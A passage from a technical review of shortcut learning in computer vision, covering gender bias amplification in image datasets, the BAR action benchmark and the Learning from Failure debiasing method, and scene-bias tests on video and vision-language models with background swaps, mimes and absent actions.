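In the balanced versions, each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women, yet amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are the cause. If children often appear in cooking scenes and also appear more often with women, a network that associates children with cooking will predict cooking more often for women, even if the dataset contains equal numbers of men and women cooking.

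The size of the effect is less certain, because the attacker received the network's detailed scores in one case and only yes-or-no labels in the other. Detailed scores can reveal more about gender even when the final decisions are the same. Zhao and colleagues' measure cannot detect amplification on perfectly balanced data, because no pair has a bias above one half. Tokas and colleagues confirmed that it gave zero on a balanced part of COCO, where a gender classifier increasingly used skis and ski poles as the researchers hid more of the person. However, they had balanced only 12 kinds of object, which did not include skis or ski poles.

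### Removing the cues or accounting for them

Since balancing the labels was not enough, Wang and colleagues tried to remove gender from what the network uses. They added a critic that tries to predict gender from the network's internal description of the image, and trained the main network to minimise

*L* = *L*(task) − λ*L*(critic)

where *L*(critic) is the critic's error and λ sets how much weight the network gives to increasing it. On COCO, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. Blacking out a rectangle around each person left slightly more amplification (5.3 points) and reduced F1 to 41.8. Removal can therefore work fairly well without ruining the classifier, though it was incomplete.

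Hiding people has another drawback if the network must also predict gender. Wang and Russakovsky found that hiding people reduced the influence of gender on the predicted objects but increased the influence of objects on the predicted gender. The network relied more on the surroundings because less of the person was visible.

Meister and colleagues think that removing all such cues is largely infeasible. In a version of the critic method that blacks out parts of the image, they found that 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because background fills most of a typical photograph and random removal would also take mostly background. Their more general argument is stronger. A sports field gives information about gender, but it also helps a network recognise a tennis racket. They recommend reporting accuracy by group and using methods that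 explicitly account for gender, such as separate classifiers for each group. They also want developers to decide which links between gender and image content are acceptable for a given use.

Removal is more promising for evaluation, because the test pictures need only differ in gender. Smith and colleagues used an image editor to make a male and a female version of the person in each COCO photograph, leaving the rest unchanged, so each background appears equally often with both genders. But the editor can introduce other differences, as with the edited faces, which is why Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing.

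They propose reporting how much a bias score changes under simple alterations alongside the score itself. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers as

*β* = bias × (1 + *α*Δ)

where Δ is the average relative change and *α* is the weight given to stability. But the first model gets the better combined score only if *α* is greater than 2, and nothing in the data determines what *α* should be. Reporting both numbers separately avoids that choice, and giving the direction of each change would make them more informative.

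Some systems do not need to predict gender. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that captioning software could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman", so that a keyboard or a handbag in the photograph would not affect the choice of word. The person's appearance could still influence which objects the software reports.

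## Actions recognised from their usual places in still photographs

The setting of a photograph also gives clues to what the people in it are doing, which helps a classifier except when someone does the same thing in an unusual place. Nam and colleagues built the Biased Action Recognition dataset (BAR) to test for this shortcut. Its training photographs show each of six actions in a typical setting, while its test photographs show the same actions elsewhere. For instance, a climber might be on ice instead of rock, or a diver at a pool instead of underwater.

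### Six actions and their usual places

Nam and colleagues chose the actions by looking through imSitu, the activity dataset in which a model had exaggerated the link between women and cooking. They wanted each action to be photographed in its own kind of place, so that the place alone would identify the action.

| Action | Place in the training photographs | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
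| Climbing | Rock wall | 326 | 105 |
| Diving | Underwater | 520 | 159 |
| Fishing | Water surface | 163 | 42 |
| Racing | Paved track | 336 | 132 |
| Throwing | Playing field | 317 | 85 |
| Vaulting | Sky | 279 | 131 |
| Total | | 1,941 | 654 |

The photographs came from Google Image Search and two action datasets, one of which was imSitu. Some classes combine several activities; throwing, for example, includes hurling, pitching and flinging. Crowd workers then sorted the pictures. For vaulting, they judged whether a picture clearly showed a person pole vaulting and whether the background was sky, and drew a box around the sky. Pictures of an action in its typical place went into the training set, and pictures of it elsewhere went into the test set.

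An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, averaged 51.9% on the test photographs over three runs, where guessing would score about 17%. It recognised 66.9% of the vaulting photographs, 59.1% of the climbing ones and only 28.6% of the throwing ones. The climbing score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) gives more direct evidence that a network can use the place to classify an action. A simple convolutional network classified 99.4% of the BAR training images correctly but only 21.4% of the test images. That drop alone proves little, because a network can memorise its training images. The paper also reports which parts of an image changed the network's answer when they were altered. For the climbing class, altering rock caused 46.2% of the changes, and the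 only other parts that caused at least 4% were trees, dirt and mountains. This network therefore used the scenery, although rock may come first partly because it fills so much of the picture.

### Networks fit the easy cue first

Nam and colleagues used BAR to test Learning from Failure, a debiasing method based partly on the observation that a bias attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target. In Colored MNIST, their dataset of coloured digits, the link between digit and colour made networks much worse at naming the digit but hardly affected their naming of the colour.

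They found the same asymmetry in small photographs of ten kinds of object, altered with ten kinds of image damage, such as fog and frost. When 99% of the training images had the usual damage for their object, accuracy at naming the object fell from 80.0% to 22.7%, while accuracy at naming the damage fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. With milder damage, which is harder to detect, accuracy at naming the object was higher, at 35.4%. This fits the explanation, but mild damage also leaves the object easier to see.

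The researchers also studied the order of learning by tracking the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting digits. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on aligned digits soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting digits rose at first and only then began to fall. The two losses fell almost together when the task was to name the colour.

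In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tracked training for longer on damaged photographs, 5% of which were bias-conflicting. The network learned the shortcut in roughly the first 60 of 500 passes through the data. It eventually fitted the conflicting training images too, but remained inaccurate on new conflicting images, so it had apparently memorised the training examples instead of learning to recognise the objects.

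A more recent result also supports this order. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trained a helper network for a single pass through a set of coloured digits, and its guesses already matched the colours closely. Using those guesses in place of colour labels to debias another network raised accuracy from 75.1% to 92.0% when 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour.

### How Learning from Failure works

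This is the method that brought little or no benefit on UTKFace. It trains two networks at the same time. The biased network, which is meant to learn only the shortcut, picks out the images that the debiased network should concentrate on. Only the debiased network is useful after training.

Ordinary training minimises the cross entropy, CE = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The biased network instead minimises the generalised cross entropy:

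GCE = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

The constant *q* lies between 0 and 1, and Nam and colleagues set it to 0.7. As *q* approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross entropy. For larger values, each image's effect on the network is *p*^*q* times its effect under ordinary training, so hard images, for which *p* is low, have less influence.

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability *p* of 0.9 for an easy image and 0.01 for a hard one. Ordinary training pushes up the correct label's score with a strength of 1 − *p*, which is 0.10 for the easy image and 0.99 for the hard one, so the hard image has about ten times as much influence. Under the generalised version, the strengths are 0.093 and 0.039. The hard image now has less than half the influence of the easy one, so the network keeps strengthening its early guesses instead of correcting them.

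The debiased network uses ordinary cross entropy, but multiplies the loss for each image *x* by a weight:

*W*(*x*) = CE(biased) / [CE(biased) + CE(debiased)]

The weight is close to 1 when the biased network does much worse on an image than the debiased one, and close to 0 when it does much better. The table gives an invented example for two pictures of the digit 7.

| Picture | Biased network's probability for "7" | Debiased network's probability for "7" | Weight |
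| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 in its usual colour | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.51) = 0.09 |
| 7 in another colour | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.92) = 0.77 |

If 99 of 100 sevens looked like the one in the usual colour, the other one would have about 8% of the total weight instead of 1%. Nobody has to label the colours, but Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to judge whether the bias attribute is the easier one to learn in a given dataset.

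On Colored MNIST with a 99% link between colour and digit, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which requires colour labels, reached 71.3%. Learning from Failure depended on exaggerating the biased network's bias. When the researchers trained that network with ordinary cross entropy instead, the debiased network scored only 49.9%. A network trained the ordinary way also learns something about the digits, so its mistakes do not reliably identify the bias-conflicting images.

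On BAR, the method raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%, with gains on all six actions. Accuracy rose to 79.4% for climbing and 71.8% for vaulting, but only to 33.7% for throwing.

It isn't clear why the method helped on BAR. It is supposed to work by giving more weight to bias-conflicting images, but *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) points out that the BAR training set contains none. The method may have given more weight to photographs in which the place was less obvious than usual, or to those that were harder to classify for any reason.

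### Later comparisons on BAR

Other researchers found a much smaller benefit. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) retested both kinds of training on BAR in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*. Lee, Park and colleagues made a 1% version of BAR, with 14 training photographs that showed an action outside its usual place, and a 5% version with 85. Wang and colleagues used the same percentages.

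| Comparison | Out-of-place training images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nam and colleagues | None | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Ahn and colleagues | None | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| Lee, Park and colleagues | 1% | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Lee, Park and colleagues | 5% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 79.3% | 80.3% |

The teams used different training settings, so the useful comparison is within each row. Most of the original 11-point advantage seems to have come from a weak baseline. In Ahn and colleagues' rerun, ordinary training did about as well as Learning from Failure had in 2020. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also reports a higher score for ordinary training on BAR than earlier papers did, and reports that Learning from Failure sometimes did worse than ordinary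 training on celebrity portraits.

Even the small advantage in Wang and colleagues' comparison disappears in their results for the separate actions.

| Action | Ordinary, 1% out of place | Learning from Failure, 1% | Ordinary, 5% out of place | Learning from Failure, 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climbing | 75.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 84.2% |
| Diving | 52.6% | 67.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| Fishing | 75.0% | 69.4% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
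| Racing | 85.5% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Throwing | 48.4% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Vaulting | 71.2% | 71.1% | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Mean of the six | 68.0% | 66.8% | 79.3% | 78.0% |

The paper's averages for ordinary training match the means in the last row, but its averages for Learning from Failure (68.3% and 80.3%) are higher than the means of that method's six scores. The averages for the two methods may have been calculated differently. If every action counts equally, Learning from Failure scores slightly lower than ordinary training. With 1% of the photographs out of place, it did much better on diving but no better on any other action.

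Lee, Park and colleagues found a likely reason in their 1% version of BAR, where the biased network correctly classified 69.1% of the out-of-place test photographs. A network that relied only on the place should have got most of them wrong. On coloured digits, by comparison, the biased network scored 15.0% on the unbiased test. Its mistakes on BAR were therefore a poor guide to which training photographs were out of place. The researchers attribute the high score to the few out-of-place photographs in the training data, from which the biased network learns part of the real task. Pretraining on ImageNet may also have given it features useful for recognising people and equipment.

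Their remedy is to train five biased networks briefly, drop the training images that are hard for at least three of them, and train the final biased network on the rest. On BAR, this removed about half the out-of-place photographs and less than 2% of the others. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.4% in the 1% version and from 83.0% to 83.9% in the 5% version. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this remedy gave a mean accuracy over the six actions of 69.5% and 79.8%, only slightly better than ordinary training.

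Learning from Failure has performed better on coloured digits. With 1% of the digits in an unusual colour, Wang and colleagues measured 48.5% for ordinary training and 72.3% for Learning from Failure. But the advantage depends on a very strong link between the bias attribute and the target. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) also tested training sets in which 20% of the images were bias-conflicting. On digits, Learning from Failure scored 90.8%, against 92.8% for ordinary training. On faces, with age as the target and gender as the bias attribute, it scored 83.6% against 95.5%.

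They also criticise earlier studies for not explaining how they chose their settings and when to stop training. Because bias-conflicting images are rare in the validation data too, they propose making these choices by the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*), where *a* is the accuracy on bias-aligned images and *c* the accuracy on bias-conflicting ones. If *a* is 98% and *c* is 40%, the harmonic mean is 57%, so a network can't score well if it does badly on the rare images. The measure is still unreliable on BAR, where the validation set for their 1% version had only six bias-conflicting photographs.

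### Why the training set cannot settle the question

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, object that no method could determine from the BAR training set alone that the task is to recognise actions. Every climber in it is on a rock wall, and no other action takes place on one. The labels therefore fit "rock wall" exactly as well as "climbing", and the same data could equally train a network to recognise places. The network receives only a class number, not the word "climbing", so the label's name can't show which is meant.

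More photographs of the same kind would not help either, since each would again fit both readings. If a network trained on such data does recognise the action, something outside the data must have favoured it. That could be pretraining, a few photographs taken elsewhere, a person who inspects what the network uses, or a design choice. Learning from Failure, for example, assumes that the easiest cue is the wrong one, which would do harm on a task where that cue was right.

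Teney and colleagues used images made of four blocks to demonstrate the problem: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In training, each block predicted the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks from different random starts, and all 32 used only the handwritten digit. When only one of the other blocks was informative, the networks did no better than guessing.

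Their own method leaves the choice of cue until after training. It trains many classifiers together and penalises them for relying on the same features, by minimising

Σ *R*(*g*ᵢ) + λ Σ ∇*g*ᵢ · ∇*g*ⱼ

Here *R*(*g*ᵢ) is the training error of classifier *g*ᵢ, and the gradient ∇*g*ᵢ is how its output changes with each feature of a training image. The product of two gradients is large when two classifiers depend on the same features in the same way. The second sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 96 classifiers, the method found some for each of the four blocks, although the best of those using the small photograph was only 61.7% accurate.

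On BAR, the researchers trained 64 classifiers on features from a pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network than the one Nam and colleagues used. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% without the penalty to 64.4% with it, and the best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. But the researchers picked the best classifier by its accuracy on the test photographs, to show what a perfect choice would achieve. A developer would need some out-of-place photographs, or another source of information, to make that choice.

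The argument applies in full only when the training set has no bias-conflicting images, as in the original BAR. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested debiasing methods under that condition on several datasets. The existing methods were very accurate on bias-aligned images but failed to learn a debiased classifier. Its own method detects likely bias attributes and edits the training images to create bias-conflicting ones. This is consistent with Teney and colleagues' argument, because choosing which attributes to edit adds information that the labels do not contain.

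### How hard the out-of-place photographs are

The original BAR test has no new photographs of actions in their usual places, so it cannot measure how much accuracy a network loses when the place changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing on 280 photographs of actions in their usual places and 280 of actions in other places. The table gives the results for ordinary training, with the accuracy in the usual place calculated from the other figures they report.

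| Out-of-place training images | Accuracy in the usual place | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 (1%) | 97.9% | 64.8% | 33.1 points |
| 76 (5%) | 99.0% | 82.7% | 16.3 points |
| 370 (20%) | 99.6% | 90.5% | 9.1 points |

Adding 63 photographs of actions outside their usual places to the first training set raised accuracy on such photographs by 18 points. Learning from Failure, which reweights the existing training photographs, changed that accuracy by at most 1.3 points in any of the three versions.

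The last row also shows that a network of this kind can classify 90.5% of the photographs correctly, so their difficulty accounts for at most 9.5 of the 35 points of error in the first row. This does not prove that the rest of the error came from ignoring the action, because the network may have learned from the added photographs to recognise more places where people climb, such as ice or indoor walls, rather than what climbing looks like.

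For some actions, low accuracy probably reflects the difficulty of the action more than a reliance on the scene. In Wang and colleagues' results, raising the share of out-of-place photographs from 1% to 5% increased ordinary accuracy on diving from 52.6% to 85.2%, but on throwing only from 48.4% to 52.1%. Throwing covers several activities, and the thrown object is often small or already out of the picture. The 28.6% accuracy that Nam and colleagues reported for throwing is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

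A change of place can also change how the action looks. A diver underwater may be swimming with an air tank, while a diver at a pool may be in mid-air in swimwear, so a network trained on pictures of the first could fail to recognise the second even if it ignored the background. A matched control would keep the person the same and change only the background, as researchers have done with video.

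## Video models tested with backgrounds swapped or people removed

Scene bias, also called background bias, is a model's reliance on the place or background when recognising an action. To measure it, researchers have made matched comparisons by editing videos, either replacing the background behind a person or removing the person from the scene.

### Actions recognised without the person

In one of the earliest tests, *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) tried to hide the people by blacking out the middle of every frame in the test clips. Their network, trained on UCF101, a set of YouTube clips of 101 actions, still named the right action in 47.4% of the masked clips, compared with 84.3% of unaltered clips and 56.9% when only the middle was visible. Guessing would get about 1%. However, the masking left people partly visible in 29.5% of the clips.

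Half of this network analysed single frames and the other half analysed motion. With the middle of each frame blacked out, the single-frame half alone scored 45.3% and the motion half alone scored 26.8%, so most of the remaining information came from static cues, those visible in a single frame.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, repeated the test on Kinetics, a much larger collection with 400 actions. They used a detector to find people and covered them with grey boxes, or covered everything outside the boxes. They also trained new networks on the altered videos.

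| Training videos | Tested on unaltered videos | Tested with people hidden | Tested with the rest hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People hidden | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Everything else hidden | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

The first row shows how well an ordinary network does when part of the picture is missing. The second shows how well a network does when it has to learn from the surroundings, and 65.7% is remarkably high. For some actions, hiding the people during training even raised accuracy on unaltered videos, from 62% to 72% for the long jump and from 68% to 77% for driving a tractor.

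Weinzaepfel and Rogez say this network never saw a human in training, which is probably too strong. Their detector found nobody in 15.3% of the Kinetics videos, often because only a face or a hand was in view, so some people presumably stayed visible. The boxes also covered objects people were holding and the snow around a skier.

### Mimed actions

Mimes perform actions without the usual objects or setting, so videos of them don't need editing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, such as playing an invisible violin. Their ordinary network, which had scored 74.5% on Kinetics, scored 8.6% on these clips. It labelled a clip of someone miming playing the piano at a cloth-covered table as "massaging back".

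A simpler network that received only features describing body pose did much worse on Kinetics (32.8%) but better on the mimes (14.2%). In 584 of the mime clips, neither an object nor the scene hinted at the action. The ordinary network was right on 4.5% of these and the pose network on 12.7%. The overall scores imply that on the other 129 clips the ordinary network was right on about 26% and the pose network on about 22%, so a helpful object or scene made much more difference to the ordinary network.

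Scene bias is only part of the reason for the low scores. Mime artists exaggerate, and both networks did worse on them than on other people. Some Kinetics actions also differ only in the object, such as eating different foods, and are hard to tell apart when mimed. A pose network trained on just the 50 mimed actions reached 25.1%. Most of the clips lack both the usual object and the usual place, so the test cannot separate reliance on objects from reliance on scenes.

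### How HAT swaps backgrounds

It took hours of searching to find enough mimes. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, introduced software that makes test videos automatically, the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT). To put a person who is performing action A into the scene of action B, it works as follows:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the person in the first video, and the toolkit cuts them out.
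2. The toolkit picks a random video of action B and removes the person from that one too.
3. An inpainting network fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the background.
4. The toolkit pastes the first person onto the filled-in background, frame by frame.

The tested model then labels each swapped video. Swap human accuracy is the share it labels A, the person's action, and swap background error is the share it labels B, the background's action. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because the model can choose any of the other 398 Kinetics labels.

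B can be a random action, one of the five actions whose scenes are most similar to A's, or one of the 200 whose scenes are least similar. As a control, the toolkit also pastes people into other videos of the same action. It uses only videos in which the person fills 5% to 50% of every frame, which leaves 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics validation videos.

Chung and colleagues tested 74 publicly released models of 14 designs. When backgrounds were swapped at random, the models predicted the person's action in 16.8% of the videos on average, and the action in the video that supplied the background in 29.5%. The table shows five of the models. TSN analyses frames separately and then combines the results, TimeSformer is a transformer, and the other three use convolutions over space and time. The version of CSN in the table was pretrained on 65 million social-media videos.

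| Model | Unaltered videos | Background only | Swap within the same action | Random swap: person's action | Random swap: background's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSN | 71.8% | 49.0% | 60.2% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
| I3D | 73.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% | 17.0% | 29.9% |
| TimeSformer | 78.0% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 15.6% | 28.8% |
| SlowFast | 78.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| CSN | 82.4% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

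SlowFast's predictions also depended on the choice of new scene. When the new scene resembled the original, the model predicted the person's action in 29.2% of the videos and the action that matched the background in 29.4%. With a very different scene, the figures were 15.4% and 40.0%.

Models that score higher on the person's action don't always make fewer background errors. Pretraining on the social-media videos raised one version of CSN's score on the person's action from 19.5% to 25.3%, but its background error also rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.1%. The model seems to have become better at recognising both the person's action and the background.

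Models trained with fewer frames per video tended to rely more on the background, but the effect was small. With the person removed, TSN kept 69.4% of its original accuracy when trained on three frames and 67.9% when trained on eight.

### Image-text models and video language models

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used the swapped videos to compare three types of model. Slow-Only is an ordinary video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 are image-text models and were given only the middle frame of each video. InternVL3, tested in versions with 8 and 78 billion parameters, is a video language model, which answers questions about a video. It chose from five answers: the person's action, the background's action and three random others. The researchers also gave the other models this easier task so that all could be compared.

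| Model | Choices | Person's action | Background's action | Accuracy on Mimetics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 5.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
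| InternVL3, 78 billion | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

All of the models predicted the action associated with the background more often than the person's action, though for the larger InternVL3 the two rates were almost equal. Part of its advantage over CLIP and SigLIP2 may come from having more than one frame. When Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames, it predicted the person's action more often and the background's less often. Making the model larger increased how often it predicted the person's action but did not reduce how often it predicted the background's.

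For CLIP, the researchers also broke the results down by the action that the background came from.

| Action the background came from | CLIP named the person's action | CLIP named the background's action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting a weather forecast | 3.6% | 89.1% |
| Decorating a Christmas tree | 4.6% | 75.4% |
| Cutting a pineapple | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Ice skating | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Cleaning a toilet | 0.0% | 68.1% |
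| Dancing ballet | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Playing the clarinet | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Washing feet | 10.9% | 0.0% |

Zhou and colleagues explain that the bias is strongest for actions that nearly always occur against a distinctive background, unlike playing the clarinet, which people do in all sorts of places. But HAT counts everything except the person as background, including objects the person is using. The pineapple probably remains in the pineapple videos, so CLIP may be recognising the fruit rather than the kitchen. (Two later benchmarks, SCUBA and SCUFO, test separately for static cues in the background and on the person.) A score of 0% could also mean that CLIP rarely gives that answer for any video.

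### Adding a cut-out of the person, or changing the prompt

To reduce the bias, Zhou and colleagues gave Slow-Only a second copy of each video with everything except the person blacked out. They combined the two copies partway through the network, by either adding or stacking their features. In a third version, "weighted focus", the network itself sets the balance between person and background. If *M* is 1 for pixels on the person and 0 elsewhere, the network multiplies its features by

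(1 + *α*)*M* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *M*)

where *α* lies between −1 and 1. At 0 the features stay as they are, and at 1 the background disappears.

They trained these networks from scratch on the 50 Kinetics actions that also appear in Mimetics, then trained them again with an equal number of extra videos in which they had pasted the people onto unrelated photographs of places. Each cell gives the result without the extra videos, then the result with them.

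| Input | Kinetics, 50 actions | Person's action | Background's action | Mimetics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original video | 49.9% / 46.6% | 9.6% / 14.7% | 23.4% / 14.4% | 6.9% / 10.2% |
| Person only | 23.5% / 23.3% | 23.3% / 21.9% | 2.1% / 2.2% | 9.5% / 9.8% |
| Both, added | 52.2% / 39.7% | 12.8% / 24.3% | 20.4% / 7.7% | 7.9% / 9.1% |
| Both, stacked | 51.5% / 43.0% | 12.8% / 23.2% | 19.8% / 8.6% | 8.3% / 10.9% |
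| Weighted focus | 52.0% / 23.9% | 12.8% / 22.5% | 19.6% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 10.1% |

The paper's main result, a 3.78% reduction in background bias, is measured in percentage points. With weighted focus, background error fell by about a sixth, from 23.42% to 19.64%, and accuracy on ordinary videos rose slightly. The gain on Mimetics was one percentage point, or about seven clips.

The extra videos reduced background error much more, but accuracy on ordinary videos fell. Weighted focus then scored almost the same as the network that received only the person, which suggests that it learned to set *α* close to 1 and discard the background. Some of the improvement on swapped videos may come from training on pasted people, since the test videos contain them too. But the ordinary network's accuracy also rose on Mimetics, which has no pasted people, from 6.9% to 10.2%.

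For language models, Zhou and colleagues changed only the prompt. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with four prompts they wrote themselves and 20 written by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 received the scores after each attempt and tried to improve on them.

| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Neutral question, each answer beginning "a video of a human" | 33.9% | 46.7% |
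| Focus on the person and ignore the background | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Look at the background and not the person | 35.8% | 53.0% |
| Best prompt by GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 41.6% |

The best prompt cut background error by 9.85 points, and with it the model named the person's action more often than the one suggested by the background. The paper attributes a 4.75-point cut to its handwritten prompt about focusing on the person, but its appendix shows that this cut came from the prompt with the longer answers. That prompt also made the model name the person's action less often, so it was hardly an improvement.

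Small differences in wording had large effects. GPT-4.1's prompts all asked for much the same thing, but the model scored 45% to 47% on the person's action with ten of them and 39% to 41% with the other ten. All ten of the better prompts told the model to ignore or disregard something, as did two of the others. When told to use no background information, the model still had a background error of 50.3%, almost as high as with the neutral question.

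### What a swapped video can prove

A model that predicts the background's action in 30% of swapped videos must be using the background, because with 400 possible labels it would rarely match by chance. The result is weaker evidence that the model would still choose the background's label if it could plainly recognise the person's action, because the editing may have made that action harder to recognise. The editing removes a violinist's violin, may leave ragged edges around the person, and may make the person the wrong size for the scene.

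Swapping backgrounds between videos of the same action is meant to control for damage from cutting out the person. SlowFast gets 69.6% on these videos, but the new background is also a clue to the right answer, and SlowFast gets 56.1% from the background alone. It could therefore score well even if cutting out the person had ruined most of the action.

The network that Zhou and colleagues trained only on cut-out people had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it recognised just 23.5% of the actions. That figure is a better baseline for the ordinary network's 9.6% on videos with swapped backgrounds than its 49.9% on ordinary videos. Measured this way, the ordinary network is still biased, but less severely than the drop from 49.9% suggests.

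Some pairings also make the label doubtful. Without the ice, ice skating may be impossible to distinguish from roller skating, and a person making cutting movements beside a pineapple does appear to be cutting it.

Results on the swapped videos seem to reflect more than editing faults. Chung and colleagues found that models that named the person's action more often in swapped videos also did better on Mimetics, whose clips are unedited. This supports using HAT to rank models, though it does not show how large their bias would be in real footage.

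### Simulated videos that vary the background and the skin tone

Computer simulation avoids cutting and pasting. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, rendered 8,400 clips of a simulated person performing 20 actions, using recorded human movements. The same motion appears with seven skin textures, in three outdoor scenes and from two camera distances, so the same movements can be used to test for both scene and skin-tone shortcuts.

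One study tested five models trained on Kinetics. The background barely affected the best accuracy for jogging and cartwheels but strongly affected it for golf and celebrating. When the background was an autumn park, the models tended to give one of a few answers, such as golf, whatever the person was doing.

Two of the models did little better than guessing, so the researchers left them out of the skin-tone test. For the other three, they chose the most favourable background and camera distance for each action and changed only the skin. For two skin tones *s* and *t*, the divergence rate is

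*D*(*s*, *t*) = (number of motions that get different labels with *s* and *t*) / (number of motions)

All three models sometimes changed their answer when the figure's skin color changed. In one example, the label was "cartwheeling" for a light-skinned figure and "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, for a dark-skinned figure making the same movement. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of the three, changed its answers most often.

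The researchers then tested whether some pairs of skin tones produced more changes than others. Several did, but almost all of these differences lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the models are sensitive to skin tone but show no consistent bias between particular tones.

Even the first half of that conclusion needs a control, such as changing the colour of the shirt, because an uncertain model might change its answer just as often in that case. The study did not measure this. The divergence rate also does not show whether the new answers are worse. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence about backgrounds than about skin tone. The simulated figures may also be too unrealistic to show how the models treat real people.

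### Real videos in which the expected action is missing

Another approach uses real footage of scenes that suggest an action nobody is performing. For *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 719 clips of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 clips of empty scenes, such as a snowy mountain. A model had to answer two yes-or-no questions correctly to score, so guessing would get 25%. The five existing video language models they tested scored 6% to 44% on the actions in unusual places and 7% to 34% on the empty scenes.

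Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, used clips that keep the people and objects but leave out the action. In these clips, someone stands at a whiteboard with a marker without writing, or players dribble on a basketball court without dunking. The model chooses from 11 answers, including "None". The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Action present | Action missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
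| VideoLLaMA3, 7 billion parameters | 96.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 97.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 95.4% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 92.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 21.5% |

The best model was wrong on almost half of the clips without the action. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL did better, but a larger InternVL3 barely reduced background error on swapped videos. Letting models reason before answering raised one model's score from 34.1% to 40.4% but lowered another's from 29.6% to 20.9%.

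The scene may not cause all of these errors. The marker is also a cue, and a model may avoid "None" because it tends to accept whatever a question suggests. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the second problem by asking each question in two versions, one about whether the video shows the action and one about whether it shows nobody doing it. The best of ten models answered both versions correctly 63.1% of the time when the scene suggested an absent action, but the best score was 36.8% when an object suggested it, so objects may be the more misleading cue.

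They also measured how common each action was in each type of scene. When the action was absent, Qwen3-VL was 66.2% accurate for the least common actions and 48.6% accurate for the most common. General expectations about what people do, rather than scene bias, seem to explain much of this gap. Among the common actions, the model did worst on those that happen everywhere, such as picking something up (41.7%), and best on those particular to the scene (66.6%).

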